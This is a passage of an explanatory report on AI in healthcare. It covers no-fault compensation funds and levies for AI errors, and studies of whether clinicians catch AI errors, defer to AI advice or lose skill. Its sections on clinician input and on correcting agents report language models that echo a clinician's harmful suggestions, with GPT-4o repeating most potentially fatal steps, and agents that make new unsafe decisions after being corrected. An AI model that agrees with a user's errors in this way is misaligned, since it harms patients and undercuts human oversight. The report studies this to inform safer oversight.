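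A fund that copied New Zealand's wording might reject many of the errors it was set up to cover. ACC doesn't cover outcomes within the normal range of what people expect from treatment. If a developer publishes data showing that its program misses one tumour in ten, a miss is a normal result of using the program. The avoidability test in Sweden and Poland works better because it compares the patient's care with what good care would have achieved.

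### Setting a levy

In another invented example, hospitals use AI on 10 million scans a year. A fund budgets for 200 successful claims at an average of $100,000, plus $2 million in running costs, so it needs $22 million, or $2.20 a scan. If patients instead bring 1,000 successful claims, the fund needs more than $100 million and runs out of money before the end of March. Haykel calls the lack of data on how often AI causes harm a critical obstacle, and suggests starting with small pilots in areas where the risks are clearer.

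Under a flat levy, a careful developer pays as much as a careless one. If the fund adjusts the levy to each developer's record, a developer with twice as many claims per scan pays twice as much. Membership should be compulsory, because the developers with the safest systems would otherwise leave to avoid subsidising the rest, and the levy would have to rise for those who stayed. Hospitals should probably pay a share too, since they decide how long a radiologist has for each scan. But a small hospital might see only one claim in ten years, so its record would be a poor measure of its safety.

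### Recovering money from a careless party

A compensation fund can pay the patient first and address fault later. Holm and colleagues suggest that patients could transfer their legal rights to the fund, which could then pursue a developer for a badly designed system. Haykel gives the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund as a model. It pays victims when the responsible party can't or won't, then tries to recover the money.

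A fund is much better placed to sue than one patient. If 500 people have claims over the same program, the $100,000 test that was too expensive for the man with the missed tumour costs $200 a claim. But the fund still needs evidence. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) uses economic models to study AI that acts as a doctor, and finds that the best liability rule depends on whether the medical record can separate the AI's errors from the patient's own actions and the natural course of the disease. Chan also warns that developers can design the record on which their own liability will depend. A fund could respond by charging more for any product that doesn't keep usable logs.

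### Using claims to find errors

Löf compiles injury statistics from its claims and uses them in patient-safety projects. An AI fund could do more by recording the product and version in each claim and sending its decisions to the regulator. A group of claims about one version might reveal a fault that none of the hospitals had noticed. Haykel notes that a national programme for reporting AI incidents would, in turn, give the fund data for setting its levy.

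Claims are a poor measure of how often errors happen. Löf has seen claims rise but found no matching rise in avoidable injuries. RNZ reported ACC's caution that not every treatment injury leads to a claim. An AI fund could miss some injuries because patients didn't know that AI had played a part in their care. It would also receive no claims for near misses, so hospitals would still need their own reports. Pacian and Piekut describe a 2025 survey of 400 hospitals in Poland, which found that all collected some information on adverse events, but in such different ways that the data were largely impossible to compare.

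### Weaker deterrence

Critics fear that a developer will spend less on safety if a shared fund pays for its mistakes. *Liability for harm caused by AI in healthcare* calls fault-based liability an important means of deterrence, though it says fault is difficult to prove in AI cases. Michelle Mello, the Stanford law professor who thinks courts can handle AI claims, discusses New Zealand's approach in the University of Auckland's *Medical mishaps and ACC reform* (2026). She says people are more willing to talk and learn when fault matters less, but that not assigning it "can undercut incentives for improvement".

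Liability deters only if patients bring claims. No lawyer would take the case of the missed tumour, so the hospital and developer would pay nothing under negligence or product liability. Under an adjusted levy, they would pay something each time a patient with such an injury claimed successfully.

Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, makes a similar argument for physical injuries. Logue argues that manufacturers and deployers can prevent these injuries most cheaply, whereas patients have little reason to avoid risky AI, partly because their health insurers don't charge them more for using it. Logue would make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries arising from AI, regardless of fault, under a federal law modelled on workers' compensation that would replace state lawsuits over those injuries.

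The objection is much stronger against a scheme like New Zealand's. Earners and taxpayers fund compensation for treatment injuries there, so a developer whose program misses tumours pays nothing extra, and the bar on lawsuits probably protects it too. ACC's *FAQs for Working with AI in healthcare* (2026) states that the health provider remains legally and professionally accountable if AI causes harm, and that this accountability doesn't pass to the developer or vendor. In *Working with AI in healthcare* (2026), ACC expects providers to have systems for managing adverse events and near misses from AI, but the document doesn't apply to developers. Clinicians can therefore still become liability sinks, through professional complaints instead of lawsuits.

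Some scholars doubt that lawsuits do much to improve safety. PSNet's *No-fault compensation for medical injuries* (2011) summarises an article in which David Studdert and Troyen Brennan questioned the presumption that removing liability would weaken doctors' incentives to provide good care, and outlined a Swedish-style system for the United States. They were writing about doctors, who must meet professional standards and answer to regulators. A software company may have to do neither if its product isn't a medical device, so it probably needs the financial incentive of liability more.

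### Cost and unequal treatment

Holm and colleagues concede that expected cost is the most common barrier to introducing no-fault schemes. Many more patients can claim, and the savings on lawyers may not cover the cost of the additional claims. In New Zealand, accepted treatment injury claims slightly more than doubled between 2014/15 and 2024/25, while annual payments quadrupled from NZ$101 million to NZ$412 million. Part of the increase in payments comes from older claims, because ACC may support a badly injured patient for many years.

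The scheme's overall losses are weaker evidence. ACC's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) gives a deficit of NZ$1.5 billion, down from NZ$7.2 billion the year before. But treatment injuries accounted for only about 5% of the NZ$8 billion ACC spent supporting injured people, so most of the losses must come from elsewhere.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that making companies liable without fault would duplicate cover that people already have and raise the total cost of insurance, perhaps by more than the gain in safety is worth. A fund could limit this duplication by paying only for losses that a patient's other insurance doesn't cover. The present system is expensive too. The Niskanen Center, a US think tank that favours trying no-fault compensation, notes that malpractice lawsuits are widely criticised for costing a great deal and giving injured patients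 little.

An AI-only fund would also treat similar patients differently. Suppose a radiologist working without AI misses the same kind of tumour in another man. The patient has the same cancer and the same losses, but the fund pays him nothing and he has to look for a lawyer. Hospitals would also have a reason to describe their own mistakes as AI errors, so that the fund would pay for them.

New Zealand has had a similar division for decades. The reformers who designed its scheme wanted it eventually to cover illness as well as injury, but Parliament never extended it. According to *Treatment Injury in New Zealand* (2016), people who can't work because of illness still receive much less generous benefits than people with covered injuries.

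Covering all avoidable medical injuries, as Sweden does, would remove the unfairness between the two men. Holm and colleagues think an AI fund could gradually lead to such coverage, because AI will play a part in a growing share of claims. Until then, the best reason for treating some patients differently is Tran's argument that a state owes something to the people in an experiment it sets up. On that reasoning, Utah should compensate a patient who is harmed when Doctronic's AI wrongly renews a prescription during the pilot, but it would owe nothing to a patient whose tired doctor made the same mistake.

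## Whether clinicians catch AI errors and can work without the AI

How often everyone misses an error, leaving a compensation fund to pay the patient, depends largely on the clinicians who see the AI's output first. The nurses' unions, who want a protected right to override the AI, assume that clinicians can tell bad advice from good. Supporters of built-in safe states doubt this, but they assume that staff can still do the work once the AI is off. Many studies have tested whether clinicians can spot bad advice, but hardly any have tested whether they can work without the AI.

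### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

The most encouraging result for the unions comes from an Imperial College London study, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). Thirty-eight intensive-care physicians worked in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis and chose hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The physicians then saw an AI's recommended doses on a screen and could revise their own. They also said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give its doses automatically.

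The AI was fictional, and the researchers wrote its six recommendations. Four were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme over- or underdosing. Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's headline figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations also counts requests for a senior opinion, which would probably have stopped the dose too. The 29% counts only outright stops, so the two headline figures aren't quite comparable.

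Less experienced physicians asked for senior help 70% of the time, compared with 28% for more experienced physicians. When those requests were counted, the two groups handled unsafe advice about equally well, but a junior doctor on a night shift may have nobody to ask.

Half of the physicians provided usable eye-tracking data. They fixated on unsafe recommendations 37% more often than on safe ones, but they spent no more time on the AI's explanations and didn't go back to the monitor or the chart to find out what was wrong. They seem to have recognised a dangerous dose on sight, which works for an extreme dose but not for one that is wrong only because of something in the chart. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse made as many as three scripted comments to try to change the physician's mind, but such comments succeeded only 5% of the time.

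Festor and colleagues also measured how far each physician's own dose moved towards the AI's. A physician who planned 100 ml of fluid, saw the AI recommend 500 ml and then chose 200 ml had moved a quarter of the way. This shift did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, so a physician might refuse to let the AI administer its recommended dose but still adjust her own towards it.

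The conditions favoured the physicians. They had no time pressure, they knew that nobody had tested the AI on live patients, and a third of the advice was unsafe. The errors were also fairly obvious. The companion paper *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* reports that doctors who piloted the cases agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. The simulation shows that physicians can catch a dangerous dose when they are looking at it, but it can't show how often they would do so during a busy night shift.

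Real tools should also make unsafe recommendations much less often. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are unsafe, and physicians stop them at the rates in the simulation. They would stop about 17 of the unsafe recommendations and miss three, but they would also reject about 284 safe ones. Rejecting safe advice does not necessarily harm the patient, since the physician's own dose may be just as good. But about 17 in every 18 entries in the override log would be rejections of safe advice.

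### Advice that is wrong but plausible

Errors are harder to catch when experts find the case difficult. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) used a real model. On the records of 6,928 past patients, its recommendations looked better overall than the original clinicians' decisions, but not in some kinds of complex case. The researchers then gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six complex written cases, with AI advice on all but one. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment.

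Without AI, physicians chose an optimal treatment 47% of the time. Those who saw a single recommended treatment did so 56% of the time, although always following the advice would have yielded only 32%. When the advice was poor, they often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as slightly more fluid or a lower dose of vasopressor. A few wrote that the AI had made them think harder, and one felt that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

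This is better than blind acceptance, but the gain over working without AI was not statistically significant. Physicians also chose the AI's exact recommendation 27% of the time, compared with 8% when they hadn't seen it, and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. Less forceful advice also misled physicians. Some saw only a list of treatments to avoid, and when that list wrongly included good treatments, the share who chose a listed treatment fell from 16% to 4%.

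Other experiments have found larger losses. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which wrong advice from a language model lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though they had 20 hours of AI training. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes a test of remote patient monitoring. Accurate AI predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%, but the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%, even when the accompanying data didn't support them.

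The difference may arise partly because the physicians in the Imperial simulation had already chosen a dose when they saw the AI's, so they had something to compare it with. The type of error may also matter, because an extreme dose looks wrong by itself, while a mistaken diagnosis may not.

### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and an internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes as she writes them. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice she can open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up she must acknowledge, but she can then continue with her own plan.

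*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits in 15 clinics run by Penda. Penda gave an AI decision support tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. Physicians who didn't know which visits had involved AI rated a sample of 5,666 and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Agreement between raters about what counted as an error was only fair, and OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it.

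Penda also ran the tool silently for the other clinicians, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have received. In the first weeks, seeing the alerts made almost no difference, and 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then made the software faster, coached its clinicians, and told each one how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other. The tool's effect on treatment errors was small and uncertain in the first month and became clear only after this campaign. Penda got clinicians to heed the alerts partly by tracking individuals, a kind of monitoring that the Right to Override Act would restrict in the United States. Heeding them also took time, and the median visit lasted about three minutes longer with the tool.

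Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them in the AI group. In three of the seven, the tool had issued alerts that would probably have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen and followed them. One patient, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, died. The tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the infant's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because at that stage the software didn't display red alerts reliably or record who had acknowledged them.

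In three other reports, the tool failed to suggest a safer course, for example when a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. In the last report, the notes didn't contain the detail the tool needed. Reviewers found no report in which the tool's advice had created a new risk. But 12 reports are very few for almost 40,000 visits, and they include only problems that somebody noticed.

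A green tick was also weak evidence that treatment was correct, and a clinician who relied on it would have missed many errors. Raters found a treatment error in 34% of visits that ended with a green tick for treatment, compared with 68% of visits that ended in red.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the follow-up to this, the randomised trial mentioned earlier, with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, not a significant difference. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but could have missed a smaller benefit. Officers with the tool wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans.

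An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. It judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the officer's choice was justified in 28% of cases. Officers in these clinics disregarded good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice.

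An earlier field study appears to show the reverse. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed the 1,469 Kenyan consultations mentioned above. These took place in 2024, when clinicians had to click a button to consult the AI. Clinicians adopted 58% of the 115 harmful recommendations, at least in part, but only 22% of the beneficial advice.

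Reluctance to revise a plan could explain much of both results, since it leads people to ignore a good correction and to keep a mistake that the AI has approved. Clinicians probably did not prefer harmful advice. A later check of the most serious cases found that most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down, so the clinician could "adopt" the advice by changing nothing. Clinicians made no change in response to the AI in 62% of the consultations.

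Field studies show what clinicians do with real patients and queues, which simulations can't show. But reviewers have only the notes, so they can't tell whether a clinician rejected an alert, misread it or never saw it. Serious harm is also rare in primary care, so Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions.

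### Good advice that doctors leave out

American doctors also leave out good advice from AI. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Expert physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for how much each would help or harm the patient.

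In the randomised part, 101 US generalist physicians each wrote management plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The score rewarded appropriate actions and penalised harmful or missing ones, with more weight on serious errors. Physicians scored higher with access to AI, but still lower than many AI systems working alone.

The researchers then read the conversations. GPT-5.4 had often suggested appropriate actions that the physician left out of the plan, and physicians had thought of appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 missed. If the physicians had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the AI. Some physicians never used the AI they were offered, and those who did averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it per case.

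The same work suggests why clinicians miss some AI errors. Across the systems tested, omissions made up more than 80% of the errors with potential for severe harm. A doctor can check each line of a recommendation and find nothing wrong when the error is a missing test. To notice it, she has to work out for herself what the recommendation should contain. The family doctor who signed a note that omitted a penicillin allergy faced the same difficulty.

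These were written plans for outpatients, and the scores don't measure what would have happened to the patients. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which doctors may do without writing them down. The tests of AI systems alone measured the potential for harm if somebody followed the output exactly. By that measure, the worst system could have caused severe harm in 25% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

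### When the AI repeats the clinician's mistake

A clinician and an AI check each other well only if they make different mistakes. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure how often the two are wrong on the same cases before adopting a tool. In their invented example, a hospital tests 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 80 of them, only the AI in 60, and both in 15. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven. The overlap is twice that, perhaps because some cases are hard for everyone, so the hospital shouldn't count on either to catch the other's mistakes.

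Testing whether a clinician and an AI tool make the same errors is a sound idea, but few hospitals could do it. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if the errors it shares with the clinician exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. They calculate that a clinician and an AI with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. They know of no hospital that has published such an audit.

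Even a well-matched clinician and AI can start to make the same errors once they share information. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 variants of eight language models on 61 published cases, with and without a clinician's opinion. When the clinician's list of possible diagnoses included the right one, the models were on average 20 percentage points more likely to include it too. When the list left it out, they were 5 points less likely to include it, and GPT-4o was 30 points less likely.

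The researchers also had the simulated clinician recommend harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that experts had rated potentially fatal, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%. Penda's tool ran on GPT-4o and read the clinician's notes before commenting, which may partly explain why it endorsed some of her mistakes. When the researchers ran each case 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the answers, the average share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated fell from 32% to 5%.

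A model test like this can isolate one cause by changing only what the clinician tells the AI, which is nearly impossible in a busy clinic. But the clinician's part is scripted, and a real clinician might notice that the AI was merely agreeing with her, or might be reassured and stop looking.

The obvious remedy is for the clinician and the AI to each answer before seeing the other's opinion. In an analysis of 58 cases that Amoei and colleagues cite, the AI reproduced all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% of the time when it answered first. Amoei and colleagues propose that clinicians record their own judgment before the AI answers or in parallel, and send disagreements to an independent second clinician. That takes time, and a clinic with one officer on duty has no second clinician.

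### Correcting an AI that keeps working

When a doctor overrides a sepsis alert, she treats the patient herself, so the AI's error goes no further. But an agent that plans a patient's care over several days keeps making decisions after she overrules one. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens after a decision is overruled. It replayed 300 cases in stages to several AI systems, giving each system only the evidence available at that stage. The cases came from a Chinese hospital, a US hospital database and a set of teaching cases.

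In the Chinese hospital's cases, 55% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The most common failure was omitting an urgent action.

The researchers then went back to each system's first error and tried different responses, including a bare instruction to reconsider and a structured correction that stated the problem, the right action and the reason for it. Physicians and other clinically trained reviewers judged the results for 150 errors. The bare instruction fixed 24.8% of them, and the structured correction fixed 73.6%. The same content in ordinary prose worked equally well, so a clinician needs to explain the error but doesn't need a special form.

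Yet only 39.6% of the cases that received a structured correction stayed safe over the next two decision points.

| What the system did after a structured correction | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Fixed the error and made no new unsafe decision | 39.6% |
| Fixed the error, then made a new potentially unsafe decision | 21.4% |
| Fixed the error, but its next decision was still not clinically defensible | 12.6% |
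| Did not fix the error | 26.4% |

Chen and colleagues think part of the explanation is that a correction relies on the evidence available when the error occurred, and the system may keep applying the correction after the evidence has changed. Suppose an AI fails to recommend a blood thinner for a patient with a suspected heart attack, and a doctor corrects it. The next day, tests show that the patient is bleeding. The blood thinner is now dangerous, but the system continues it because the doctor said the patient needed it.

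The data partly support this explanation. After a structured correction, 21% of the new unsafe problems were claims that the new evidence didn't support, compared with 13% after a bare rejection. Reviewers rarely found that the correction itself had introduced a risk. But most of the new problems were of other kinds, and Chen and colleagues say finding their causes will take further experiments.

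Structured corrections, which explain the error, worked much better overall than bare rejections. They led to a defensible next decision in 56% of cases, compared with 15% for bare rejections, although new unsafe problems followed 30% of structured corrections and 20% of bare rejections. A "reject" button may satisfy a rule on human oversight, but it would usually leave an agent's error in place. A hospital could put an agent in safe mode for a day or two after each correction, requiring approval for all its decisions.

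The figures may be too pessimistic for the best systems under close supervision. Nobody could step in a second time during the replay, as a doctor on a ward round would. Most of the systems were fairly small open models, and the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, ran only on the Chinese hospital's cases. It reached an acceptable diagnosis in 92% of them, but 35% of those runs still included a potentially unsafe decision. When ten reviewers rated the harm of the same 50 errors in a pilot, they agreed only slightly more often than by chance.

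### Whether the fallback works

A comparison with clinicians who have never used AI doesn't show whether staff who use it could go back to working without it, because the skills of clinicians who have never used AI can't have declined from using it.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible polyps on the video during a colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies the doctors performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after, covering 1,443 patients in total. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

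If the AI caused that drop, a hospital that switches off such a tool will find fewer adenomas than it did before buying the tool, which affects any decision about when to use safe mode. In the hypothetical hospital whose software flags deteriorating patients, nurses without the software would spot 30 of 50 such patients in time. If that figure came from records made before the hospital bought the software, it could now be too high.

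The study compared two periods, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. It also does not show whether the doctors had lost skill or had become less attentive when no marker appeared on the screen. This matters because attention might recover after a few days without the AI, while a lost skill would need retraining. The result may not carry over to tasks unlike finding polyps on a moving image, such as choosing an antibiotic.

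The Kenyan results offer some hope that clinicians can learn from an AI tool. During the study by Korom and colleagues, the share of visits in which the tool's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, but stayed at 45% to 50% among those who couldn't. Clinicians who saw the alerts seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool flagged them, though they may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert. Penda didn't switch the tool off afterwards to see whether the improvement lasted. In the later trial, Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on automated reasoning could erode skills, but they didn't measure this.

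The designs of the two tools may matter. Penda's tool comments after the clinician has written down her findings or plan, so she still has to think first. The colonoscopy software points to a polyp while the doctor is still looking, and may do some of the looking for her.

The Kenyan trial also suggests that a short shutdown at Penda might do little measurable harm, since officers without the tool had similar rates of treatment failure. Many of them had probably used an earlier version, which Penda introduced in 2024. But the trial is weak evidence about wards that rely on deterioration alerts, where a few hours' delay can be fatal.

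A hospital could test how well its staff work without the AI by copying Penda's silent mode. On randomly chosen shifts, it would hide the AI's output and count the problems that the AI flagged but staff missed. Repeating the test each year would show whether performance without the AI was declining. Someone would have to watch the hidden alerts and step in when one was urgent. In Penda's comparison group, a young adult with chest pain and a racing heart died after the tool had raised several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see.

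## Whether fear of blame changes overriding and reporting

A clinician who recognises that the AI is wrong may still follow it, because she expects to be blamed if she overrides it and the patient is harmed. If she follows it and it fails, she may not report the error, because the report would show that she went along with it. Such fear would weaken a right to override and leave investigators with fewer reports. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that some of the fear is justified, and surveys suggest that many clinicians have it. Researchers know much less about whether this fear changes what clinicians do.

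### How jurors judge a doctor who rejects AI advice

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an early experiment on 2,000 US adults. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI about a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or five times as much, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

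In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, whereas lay jurors usually decide malpractice trials in the United States.

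| Dose the doctor gave | The AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Agreed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Disagreed | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| High | Agreed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High | Disagreed | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, a doctor who gave the same dose scored about 1.2 points higher if the AI had recommended it. In 2023, the gap among US adults was 0.4 points. The penalty for disagreeing with the AI may be smaller than the first experiment suggested, but the participants came from different survey panels, so the results don't prove that Americans have become less impressed by AI.

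All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected the AI's standard advice and gave the high dose. She had departed from ordinary practice as well as from the AI's advice, so rejecting the advice explains only part of the low rating. When the AI recommended the high dose, participants in the later experiment found it about equally reasonable to accept or reject the advice. A doctor who rejects unusual advice and gives ordinary care therefore seems to run little extra legal risk, though she gains no protection either.

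These ratings are very different from jury verdicts, because participants judged one short written case without hearing opposing experts or discussing it with other jurors. In 15 of the 16 combinations, the average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants leaned towards finding the doctor's decision reasonable even after it had harmed the patient.

### Radiologists who miss what the AI flagged

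The penalty looks larger when the AI finds something the doctor misses. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In one case, a radiologist overlooked bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had flagged it.

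Telling participants about the AI's errors made them more lenient. In the version where the AI also missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from a half to a third when participants were told how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume that AI "gets everything perfect" until told otherwise.

Bernstein and his colleagues then tested whether jurors' judgments depended on when the radiologist read the scan. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes this second experiment, which had 282 mock jurors. In the case they judged, the AI correctly flagged a brain scan, but the radiologist disagreed and missed the bleed. When he had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, nearly 75% of jurors found that he had failed in his duty of care. When he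 had also read it before seeing the flag, 53% did, close to the figure for a radiologist with no AI in the earlier experiment.

Doctors who make a reading before seeing the AI's answer may therefore protect themselves as well as their patients. But reading twice takes longer, and Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that each practice has to weigh the extra time against the lower legal risk.

The radiologist can also avoid the risk by agreeing with the AI. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, said that radiologists who disagree with the AI and turn out to be wrong will have the disagreement held against them. He warned that this caution would lead to unnecessary scans, tests and anxiety for patients. Neither experiment tested that prediction, because the participants were members of the public judging a radiologist's decision.

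### When the public blames the hospital

Participants in the radiologist experiments judged only the radiologist. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (2026), by Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues, covers two studies of how people react to the hospital. According to the University of Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science, people were more likely to hold a hospital responsible, complain and consider legal action when the harm involved AI than when it involved only a human doctor. They reacted less strongly if the doctor had worked actively with the AI instead of simply relying on it. The institute reports the direction of these effects but not their size.

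This gives hospitals a reason to keep doctors closely involved. A hospital could give doctors time to question the AI or, more cheaply, make sure patients see a doctor approve its advice. The cheaper method might calm patients without making care safer, and could leave the doctor with more of the blame.

Surveys cited in *From Assistance to Autonomy* found that the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often name developers and institutions. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, however, 38% of the junior doctors said that responsibility would fall on the clinician alone, and none said that it would fall on the developer alone.

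### What clinicians fear

Clinicians are particularly wary of AI that acts without them. For *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians who can prescribe, three quarters of them physicians. No more than about 5% supported letting an AI issue new prescriptions without a clinician's approval. Support was highest, at 23.5%, for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions. Two thirds said they would not permit AI prescribing unless the system stopped for review whenever its confidence fell below a set level.

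The survey then described four cases in which an AI's prescription caused a serious reaction. In two, the AI prescribed on its own, once with low confidence and once with high. In the other two, it reported its confidence to the clinician and requested a review, and the clinician agreed with the prescription and recorded why. Respondents rated the responsibility of the developer, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient from 0 to 5.

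On average, respondents held the three organisations more responsible than the two individuals in every case. The individuals' average understates the clinician's share because it includes the patient, whom respondents blamed least. When the AI had flagged the case for review, respondents held the clinician 0.16 points more responsible if the AI's confidence was low than if it was high. LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept more responsibility when the AI discloses its uncertainty. The difference is very small, though, and respondents were judging a hypothetical colleague, which is easier than accepting liability themselves.

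The clinician didn't overrule the AI in any of the four cases, so the survey didn't measure how much blame prescribers expect for an override. Most respondents also came from one university hospital system, and people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to answer. The written comments show the fear of blame more directly. One respondent would "never want to use AI" if clinicians bore any responsibility for its mistakes, and another wanted extra pay for taking on the liability.

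Fear of blame might affect a decision when a physician disagrees with the AI. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, physicians worried about their legal position in such cases. A psychiatrist might talk to a patient whom a program has flagged as a suicide risk and judge him safe. If the patient then dies by suicide, his family's lawyer will probably ask about the flag.

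### Algorithmic deference

Some researchers expect a psychiatrist who fears blame to treat a patient as high-risk when an AI program gives that rating, even if she believes it is wrong. They call this algorithmic deference, a conscious choice not to disagree with the AI. She follows the AI because agreeing is easier to defend. Unlike a clinician with automation bias, she has noticed the mistake, so training her to spot errors would not help.

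Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, warn that deferring to AI could become a new kind of defensive medicine. They base this partly on simulated consultations in which UK doctors decided whether to start a patient on insulin or advise a caesarean section. Actors played the patients, and the researchers scripted the AI's advice, which sometimes conflicted with clinical guidance. Doctors who disagreed with the AI described feeling bewildered, guilty or doubtful. One said, "It made me second guess myself quite a lot."

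The doctors' discomfort is good evidence that they felt pressure, but weaker evidence that they gave in to it for legal reasons. The clearest remark came from a doctor who felt "slightly under pressure" to start insulin and would otherwise have continued with lifestyle changes. The AI's advice in that scenario agreed with clinical guidance, so the pressure may have pushed the doctor towards better care. Doubt is also a sensible reaction to a second opinion, and a doctor who changes her mind because the AI has persuaded her isn't deferring in this sense.

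Lawton and colleagues also cite an Alan Turing Institute survey of 929 doctors, in which 54% felt confident about ignoring an AI recommendation they disagreed with. Doctors may overestimate their independence when they answer a questionnaire, but even so, the other 46% didn't express that confidence.

Fear of liability can also lead doctors to override the AI. For *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed ten US physicians about an imaginary program that recommends drug doses. Most said they would completely disregard the AI if it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to more liability. If the mock-jury results are right, some of these physicians have misjudged their risk. They would also lose the AI's help when it could correct them.

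*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents an economic model in which physicians may use AI too little when liability is moderate, because they worry mainly about being sued. When liability is very high, they may use it too much, because the developer has invested more in making it accurate. A law that raised liability could therefore increase or reduce overrides, depending on how high liability already was and how developers responded.

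Field evidence gives little sign that deference to AI is widespread. The Kenyan clinical officers described earlier ignored sound advice much more often than they accepted bad advice. But they work under a different legal system from American radiologists, and consultation notes can't show whether a clinician who followed the AI privately thought it was wrong.

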